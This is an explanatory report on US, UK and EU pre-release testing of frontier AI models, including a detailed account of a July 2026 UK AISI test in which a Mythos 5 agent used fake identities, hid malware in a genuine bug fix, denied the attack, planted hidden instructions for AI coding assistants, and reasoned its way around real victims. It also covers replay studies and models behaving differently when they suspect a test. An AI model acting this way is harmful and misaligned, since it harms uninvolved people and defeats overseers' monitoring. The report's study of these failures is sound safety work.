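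To protect the developer, the government has to accept "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure as a condition of access. The order leaves the details to the framework. The limit on use matters because the NSA also wants such models for its own work, and a developer might agree to a test without agreeing to let the agency keep using the model afterwards.

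Finally, nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could demand an export licence for Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue based on the no-licence clause alone.

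### An imagined model goes through the process

Suppose an invented company, Larch, wants to give its new model to 40 security firms on 1 December and to the public in January.

1. Larch asks the government whether its model is covered. The threshold is classified, so Larch has to guess from its own tests whether it needs to ask.
2. The NSA runs its benchmark. Suppose the threshold is half of the tasks. The model solves 45% of them with a small computing budget and 55% with a budget 20 times as large, a gap that would fit what UK AISI found about token caps. The testers' choice of budget then decides whether the model is covered.
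3. The NSA's director consults the other officials and decides. The government shares its assessment with Larch "as appropriate", and Larch's engineers may not have the clearances to read the reasons. If the model falls short, Larch can release it whenever it likes, and the order has no provision for a second look if Larch then trains it further.
4. If the model is covered, Larch can hand it over from 1 November. It can also offer fewer days, or none.
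5. Government testers examine the model, and Larch and the government choose the early partners together. Suppose that on day 25 the testers find that the model can break into a common hospital records system. Section 3 gives them no power to extend the review. Larch can repair the safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead.
6. The 40 firms get the model on 1 December. The public gets it in January, with no further government step, even if Larch has changed it in between.

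Larch can refuse to take part at every stage, but it may not be able to avoid the label. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who objected that the NSA decides through a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order's wording supports his complaint, but the NSA cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model it does not have. If a company refused to take part, the NSA could label its model only after launch, by testing the version that customers use. That version's classifiers would probably block many of the hacking tasks, so the label would rest on weaker evidence than one the company had asked for.

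### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August, a White House official announced that the agencies' voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports the same confirmation but gives no details of the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Claims Journal (2026) noted in June that the order left open which agencies would carry out the reviews and what the reviews would involve, which gave OpenAI room to influence the outcome. Anthropic and Google presumably had the same opportunity.

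The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the framework is not. Observers had therefore expected to read it. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went over the framework with invited companies, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

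Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either. During a review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log everyone who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This avoids the trouble the institutes had with an unfinished version of o1 but leaves developers less time to fix what the testers find.

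It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment to Axios, and the UK did not respond. A month later, Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, although that may have had nothing to do with the framework.

The framework's most questionable choice is to leave out open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a classifier after launch, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters most for open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right that Chinese companies have little reason to volunteer, but American developers of open models might have done so.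 The administration has its own reason not to slow those developers down. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Industry sources told Semafor that companies officials had not briefed might not volunteer for a process they know so little about (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, amid allegations that it could hide manipulation and corruption. Hale (2026) reported this, along with criticism from the non-profit Protect Democracy, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

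### Signs of use

In June, before the framework existed, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while they worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's statement, quoted in The National (2026), described the limited launch as a step toward "a repeatable process for future model releases".

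By late August the NSA was talking to the leading developers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy on government machines, or getting a model in order to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remarks did not show that the review programme was running.

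A few days later, Sam Altman gave the clearest public sign that it was, calling the administration's review of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it," as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reported. Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI sets that threshold itself, so the rating does not show whether the NSA's director declared Astra a covered model. Altman did not disclose the review's length or findings.

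### The NSA's double role

The strongest objection to the programme came from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), in which Mingyan Liu criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it. Nobody outside has both the access and the technical skill to catch a mistake. Such mistakes are common. The institutes published two different figures for the same o1 score, and UK AISI once set up a hacking puzzle that no model could solve. Readers know about both because the testers published their work. A faulty task in a classified benchmark could put models on the wrong side of the threshold for a long time before anyone noticed.

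Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the tests. These centres do research for the government under long-term agreements, and examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and one of the centres run by the non-profit MITRE. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, which would limit the delay from an extra stage. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

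The plan would improve the accuracy of the testing more than its independence. These centres have no stake in whether a particular company's model gets the label, and they could tell the NSA that a test was broken. But they already work for the agencies that run the programme, and their contracts are with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They are therefore less likely to tell the NSA that it is worried about the wrong risks.

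The NSA also has its own interests. It already uses Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by DiMolfetta. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, the Congressional Research Service reports. An agency that wants the best hacking tools has a reason to apply the label generously, because the label brings early access. It also has little reason to ask a developer to make a model worse at hacking. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) adds that an intelligence agency now helps choose which outside organisations get the strongest models first. The order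 does not require unclassified reports to Congress about any of this.

Rosen and O'Brien's institute welcomed the order overall but found gaps in coverage. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The 30-day window opens before release to partners, so a model that a company uses only internally might never enter the process. Companies often use their strongest models internally first. The institute also suggested letting qualified outside evaluators share the work, because government testers alone may not keep up with the number of new models.

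### Consent, secrecy and speed

Critics attacked the voluntary design from opposite sides. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants Congress to pass a bill he sponsors with Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

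Both have a point, because some companies face more pressure to take part than others. A leading lab that sells to the government and has watched Commerce switch off a rival's models will probably cooperate, so "voluntary" means little for that company. A smaller developer that wasn't invited to the briefing faces much less pressure. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if reviews are too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for spies and criminals.

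The administration's main defence of the design is speed. Nextgov reported that Cairncross argued formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, and that he wanted a flexible arrangement in which companies and officials exchange information and react quickly. Models do change faster than federal rules, and the agencies built the framework in 60 days, faster than any ordinary rule-making could. But speed is a reason to keep the process easy to change, and the White House could publish a framework and still revise it every month.

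Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark itself. Hickok, though critical of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Semafor's *View* went further, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on hacking and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is probably the most realistic account of what the programme does, and it means that a review under the order offers the public little assurance about the model they will use.

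De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials have for decades published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that trigger export controls, while classifying how they assess the products. A company can therefore work out its own obligations without knowing the methods. She wants the government to do the same for models' hacking ability, and to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

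The comparison is imperfect because key length is a property of a product, while hacking ability is measured by a test. A developer that knew the exact threshold score could stop training just below it. Older American proposals instead drew the line at 10²⁶ operations of training computation, a figure a developer knows in advance. De Mooy concedes that this is only a rough screen, since further training can make a model much more capable with little extra computation. She would keep the hacking tests classified but publish a screen of this sort, so that developers would at least know when to ask.

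De Mooy also wants companies to be free to release a model when the 30 days run out, unless officials name a law that lets the government hold it back. That would give a clear answer to Larch's problem on day 25. At present the government could ask for a delay informally, as it did with GPT-5.6, and a company would have to guess what would happen if it refused.

### What happened to CAISI

In May 2026, CAISI was the government's main tester of frontier models, with new agreements that brought five developers into its programme. Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI. The Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the officials the agencies in charge must consult.

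The centre had also lost two directors in less than a year. The government hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, in April and pushed him out after four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic during the dispute with the Pentagon, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited by Tom's Hardware, although Burns had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the post. His replacement, Chris Fall, signed the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the acting director, the Associated Press reports.

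A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings about models. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with hacking or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

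The halt was narrower than these accounts suggest. CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models: GLM-5.2 in July, Kimi K3 the same month (jointly with UK AISI) and GLM-5.3 in September. Its June tests of Fable 5 are public only through a sentence that Anthropic quoted. The danger of helping criminals cannot explain this difference, because CAISI named GLM-5.3 as the best downloadable model for hacking, which would be more useful to a criminal than a report on a closed model that blocks hacking requests. The difference could be due to developers' confidentiality, since Z.ai had given CAISI nothing to keep secret, or to a wish to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese products but not American ones.

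In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA also published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break the operator's rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices cover preparing for such incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting, with steps such as confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. The advice draws partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, so developers get some benefit from what the testers learned, but the public does not find out what each model did.

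Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more influence and money to the centre, which has a budget of only $10 million. The informality is itself a problem because outsiders must depend on anonymous sources, whereas a formal transfer would create a public record of who may change a report.

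### The accord of 29 September

After a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits, Trump turned to the companies themselves. On 29 September he and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control:

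- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes faults
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from both

None of the four layers includes a government tester. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", and the signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers with testing agreements in May.

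The design resembles financial auditing, in which the audited company pays its auditor. But accountants work to detailed public standards, and a regulator can punish them for bad work. AI evaluators have no uniform rules and deal with companies much more powerful than they are, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results that hold beyond the settings of the test. The Associated Press noted that the companies can also limit evaluators' access or stop using them. In October, California created a process for validating AI auditors, under which the accord's auditors could eventually qualify.

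On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them comes from NIST or the Commerce Department. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in charge frames model safety as a matter for executive secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

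In early November it was unclear how the administration would check that companies kept their promises. On 3 December officials met the six signatories and set deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

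The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the standards the auditors are meant to check. The board committees may be reviewing compliance with rules that are only days old. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due around 1 February, too soon to include much evidence of how the audits went.

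## The July 2026 incident during a UK test of Mythos 5

One of the incidents that preceded the September accord happened during a UK AISI test. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program. It used fake identities to press the program's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

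### A simulated network with a real internet connection

On 4 August, a week after the discovery, UK AISI published its *Incident Report*. The exercise compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent had to get through a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. The testers ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

UK AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure everything the models could do. Both choices were standard in its hacking tests. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. By contrast, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in their sandbox when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

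The instructions had two weaknesses. They did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for tools, because earlier models had not seemed to need those instructions. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the limits set for it. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

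### What the agent did

The agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a developer whose email domain also appeared in the simulated network's records of recently visited addresses, and it took this coincidence as evidence of a link. It planned to put malicious code into the developer's software, wait for a machine in the simulated network to install the update, and take over that machine. The developer had nothing to do with the test, and the plan could not have worked.

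The agent tried for 34 hours to backdoor an open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It submitted a code change that hid malware behind a genuine bug fix. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes, and used a second fake account to vouch for the first. It also sent files to developers under false names and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

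The bystander, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI and had begun to doubt his own judgement, SC Media reports. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request.

UK AISI learned of the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. They had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They later worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted.

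The response to the alert was quick, but the alert came three days after the first unsanctioned action. General network monitoring raised it, since nobody had set up a system to watch the agents during the test. The agent used Tor only to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If GitHub had let it in without Tor, UK AISI might have found out much later, perhaps from GitHub or the student.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

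The institute counted 19 separate actions outside the limits of the test, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which fits the institute's statement that the other model's actions came from a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
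| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Press reports often compare 17 actions by Mythos 5 with 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. This exaggerates the difference, because most of the 17 came from one agent's long campaign. It is fairer to compare the share of runs in which such actions occurred, which was about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News pointed out that nobody had shown that the two models ran under matching conditions.

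The nine runs were not independent of one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. An open internet connection can therefore spoil a test's results as well as endanger outsiders, because one run can change the conditions of the next.

UK AISI also searched its past test transcripts for similar behaviour that it might have missed. By August it had scanned about 40,000 of them, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's experience suggests that one scan may not be enough. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment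 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's four accidents had a different cause. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. In the UK test, the connection was deliberate.

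### Replaying the attack

On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behaviour. The two studies were not fully independent, because the organisations had shared their findings while they worked and a few researchers on each side had read the unredacted transcripts. Each organisation also had a stake in the result, since UK AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model. UK AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, the private evaluator, for an outside review.

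Both teams replayed the July run by cutting the record off at a chosen point and letting a model continue from there many times, without a connection to real people. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 started the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one such point, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and an unreleased Anthropic research model did so in 0% to 13%.

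Anthropic also replayed the run from a point where the attack was already under way. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 亮出未发布 AI 模型* that Mythos 5 never stopped on its own. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 1% of replays, Opus 5.5 in 10%, and the unreleased model in 62% to 67%. So Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were much better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one. When Anthropic added information, such as that the maintainer was a real person, the newer models stopped in 95% to 100% of replays.

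Anthropic acknowledged that a replay puts a model in the middle of a conversation that another model wrote. On its own, a newer model might never have reached that point, or it might have reasoned its way to an attack by a route that the replay doesn't include.

### Warnings and orders

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the UK AISI study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated how much evidence it would take to make Mythos 5 stop. They used compaction, which happens when the record of a long task grows too long for the model to take in. The model then writes a summary and continues from that. The July summaries described real people as "personas", which passed the model's mistake on to each later stage.

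The researchers replaced such wording with neutral language. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue. They ran 25 attempts at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Another AI model with no internet access simulated responses from GitHub and other services.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every attempt, even with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers separately asked it about the situation, giving it about four clarifications, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

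When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that evidence did not change the model's behaviour, which is true of the facts the researchers supplied but not of the direct order. The original July instructions contained no such order, so a plain prohibition might well have prevented the attack. It would not have been a dependable safeguard, though, because the model still attacked in 12% of attempts, and with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

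Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear just for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

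The finding for Mythos 5.1 seems to conflict with Anthropic's result that newer models nearly always stopped once they had the facts. Both could be true if Mythos 5.1 needs several clarifications before it stops, or if the two teams started their replays at different points.

### Bad reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also counted how often each of 15 arguments they considered plainly invalid appeared when a model explained whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted character, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it made the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution, so the person standing in the way must be part of it. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic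 had released the model in June 2026.

All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and therefore that the attack could continue. A model that just reasoned badly would presumably make some mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They had no access to details of Anthropic's training, so this remains a hypothesis.

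Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its own accidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August. It cited motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, along with a failure of operational security.

This kind of reasoning could defeat a common safeguard, in which a second AI system reads a model's written reasoning and flags problems. If the model sincerely describes the target as fictional, the monitor may accept it. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own accidents. According to The Indian Express, the company also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the UK test immediately. The two statements concern different incidents, and possibly different monitors, so they don't contradict each other. UK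 AISI's testers had no such monitor running in July, so the claim about the UK test remains untested.

The UK study relied on Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the models under test, to simulate the outside world and classify the results. This is a weakness because a systematic blind spot in Opus 5 could have affected every model's scores, including its own.

### The simulations with GPT-6 Astra

A replay shows how models behave in one situation, so UK AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the problem was more general. In each, the model gets a hacking challenge with a clearly stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. It may be tempted to get around the obstacle by going through an unrelated third party, such as the maintainer of an open-source program. The testers record how far the model goes, from looking into the third party to trying to deliver malicious code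 to it.

On 28 September UK AISI published the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The October study extended the test to eight models. The last column shows the reason that appeared most often in the models' reasoning when they did not complete an attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
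| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 usually declined because the attack was off limits, while GPT-5.5 usually gave up because it could not see how to do it. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might attack, and OpenAI's later models did so more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model ran out of room for its record before the test ended.

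Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because it had worked out that nobody could get hurt, so UK AISI left it out of the main replay results. But the attacks still went beyond Astra's assigned task, and the institute recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

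The July incident, in which Mythos 5 called real people simulated, is the best argument for that recommendation. Models also make this mistake in ordinary work. OpenAI found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, its models stated that they were in a simulation. If a model behaves well only when it thinks its surroundings are real, its behaviour depends on a judgement it sometimes gets wrong.

### Better training or better guessing

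Anthropic's newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5 in both studies. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the company and the institute as disagreeing about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. UK AISI itself claims only that its data cannot separate the two explanations, not that awareness caused the improvement.

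A model that suspects it is being tested may attack more freely if it believes its targets are imaginary, as Astra perhaps did, or behave better than usual if it believes somebody is checking its ethics. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an ethics test in only 2% of its runs, whereas the newer Claude models raised it much more often. UK AISI's researchers read the transcripts of Opus 5.5 and found that this kind of suspicion generally led it not to attack.

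Some evidence points towards training. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 rarely stopped an attack before learning that the maintainer was real, but nearly always stopped afterwards. This information should have mattered less if they were reacting only to a sense of being watched. But a sentence stressing that the victim is a real person may look like a sign of an ethics test, so the result does not settle the question either.

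More realistic simulations would help, and UK AISI is working on them. The institute could also compare runs in which a model said it suspected a test with runs in which the same model did not, although a model may suspect a test without writing this down. The difficulty will probably grow, because newer models guess the purpose of a test more often.

### Securing the tests

The institute had some warning that its test environments needed attention. In an April 2026 experiment listed on UK AISI's blog, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures. Earlier in July, a model given an unsolvable puzzle had tried to get into the institute's own testing systems. UK AISI already applied detailed network controls to all its evaluations except the hacking tests, even though those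 tests involved models with their hacking safeguards off. The institute admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

After the incident it announced three changes:

- Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default, and the cyber ranges will get controls over which outside addresses an agent can reach.
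- New monitoring will watch each run as it happens and be able to flag or block actions outside the task.
- Extra checks will confirm that a task is correctly described and that the intended route can solve it.

On 1 October the institute published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained. Later that month, Anthropic confirmed that internet access was no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. In its post introducing the October investigation, AISI (2026), the institute argued that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The same month, three American agencies published voluntary practices that also cover containment and monitoring.

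Under these controls, an agent may score below its real ability because it cannot download the tools a real attacker would use. Testers can reduce this problem by supplying copies of common tools inside the range. Cutting the internet connection also makes scores more accurate in one respect, because models can no longer search online for solutions, a form of cheating that UK AISI had described a week before the incident.

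Anthropic has developed its own security practices for outside evaluators. If developers make access conditional on such practices, a government tester without legal powers must accept them or go without the model.

### Should the law require testing?

The incident became a political issue in Britain while companies could still choose whether to give UK AISI access to their models. The Record reported that this case and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic had unsettled policymakers and raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment. In November a committee of MPs asked for a bill to address UK AISI's lack of a legal right of access.

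Events after the incident strengthened the argument for a legal duty. Five weeks after the alert, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model that had attacked real people, reportedly without giving it to UK AISI first. It is unclear whether the incident played any part in this. The institute later tested the new model and found that it tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of simulated runs, against 60% for Mythos 5. That was reassuring, but the government most directly affected by the old model's behaviour could not check the new one until customers already had it.

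A duty to submit models before release would not have prevented the July incident. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and the behaviour surfaced seven weeks later, while UK AISI was running a long and difficult hacking exercise. Quick pre-release tests could easily miss this behaviour. A law aimed at this kind of risk would have to cover continued testing of models already in use, and perhaps models that a company uses only internally.

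The incident also gives companies a reasonable objection to compulsory access. A developer that must hand over a model with its safeguards off has to trust the tester's security, and here the tester let an agent loose on the internet for three days. A law requiring access could set security standards for the institute as well, and would need to say who investigates the institute's accidents. In July, UK AISI investigated its own accident and chose to bring in METR. The separate regulator that the MPs proposed could do this instead.

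Requiring access by law might also reduce its quality. For the October study, Anthropic and UK AISI shared transcripts, and the researchers could read the models' full written reasoning, including that of OpenAI's models. A company that resented a legal order might provide only what the order specified. But Anthropic's voluntary cooperation did not include the training details that UK AISI needed to test its main hypothesis, and a well-drafted law could require companies to provide them.

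As of early December 2026, British law does not require developers to involve UK AISI in their launches. The prime minister's statement after the 30 November hearing still relied on companies' goodwill.

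## The EU AI Office and its legal power to test models

The European Union already has the kind of law that a committee of British MPs asked for in November 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able, through its AI Office, to order developers to hand over models for testing and to fine those that refuse. By early December it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies but had not announced any tests.

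### Which models carry systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under the AI Act, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The testing duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

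The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many. With 10,000 such chips, the same training would take about 12 days:

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 10⁴) = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Leading developers use far more chips than that, so the threshold covers their models, along with many weaker ones. The older American proposals set the threshold ten times higher.

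Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, but they can argue that theirs is not dangerous enough to count. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Its questions and answers on general-purpose models (European Commission) list criteria for doing so, such as the model's measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from the testing duties (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Moonshot and Z.ai therefore have the same legal duties as OpenAI for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU, whereas the American framework of August 2026 excludes open-weight models. Models offered in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to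 comply.

### What providers must test themselves

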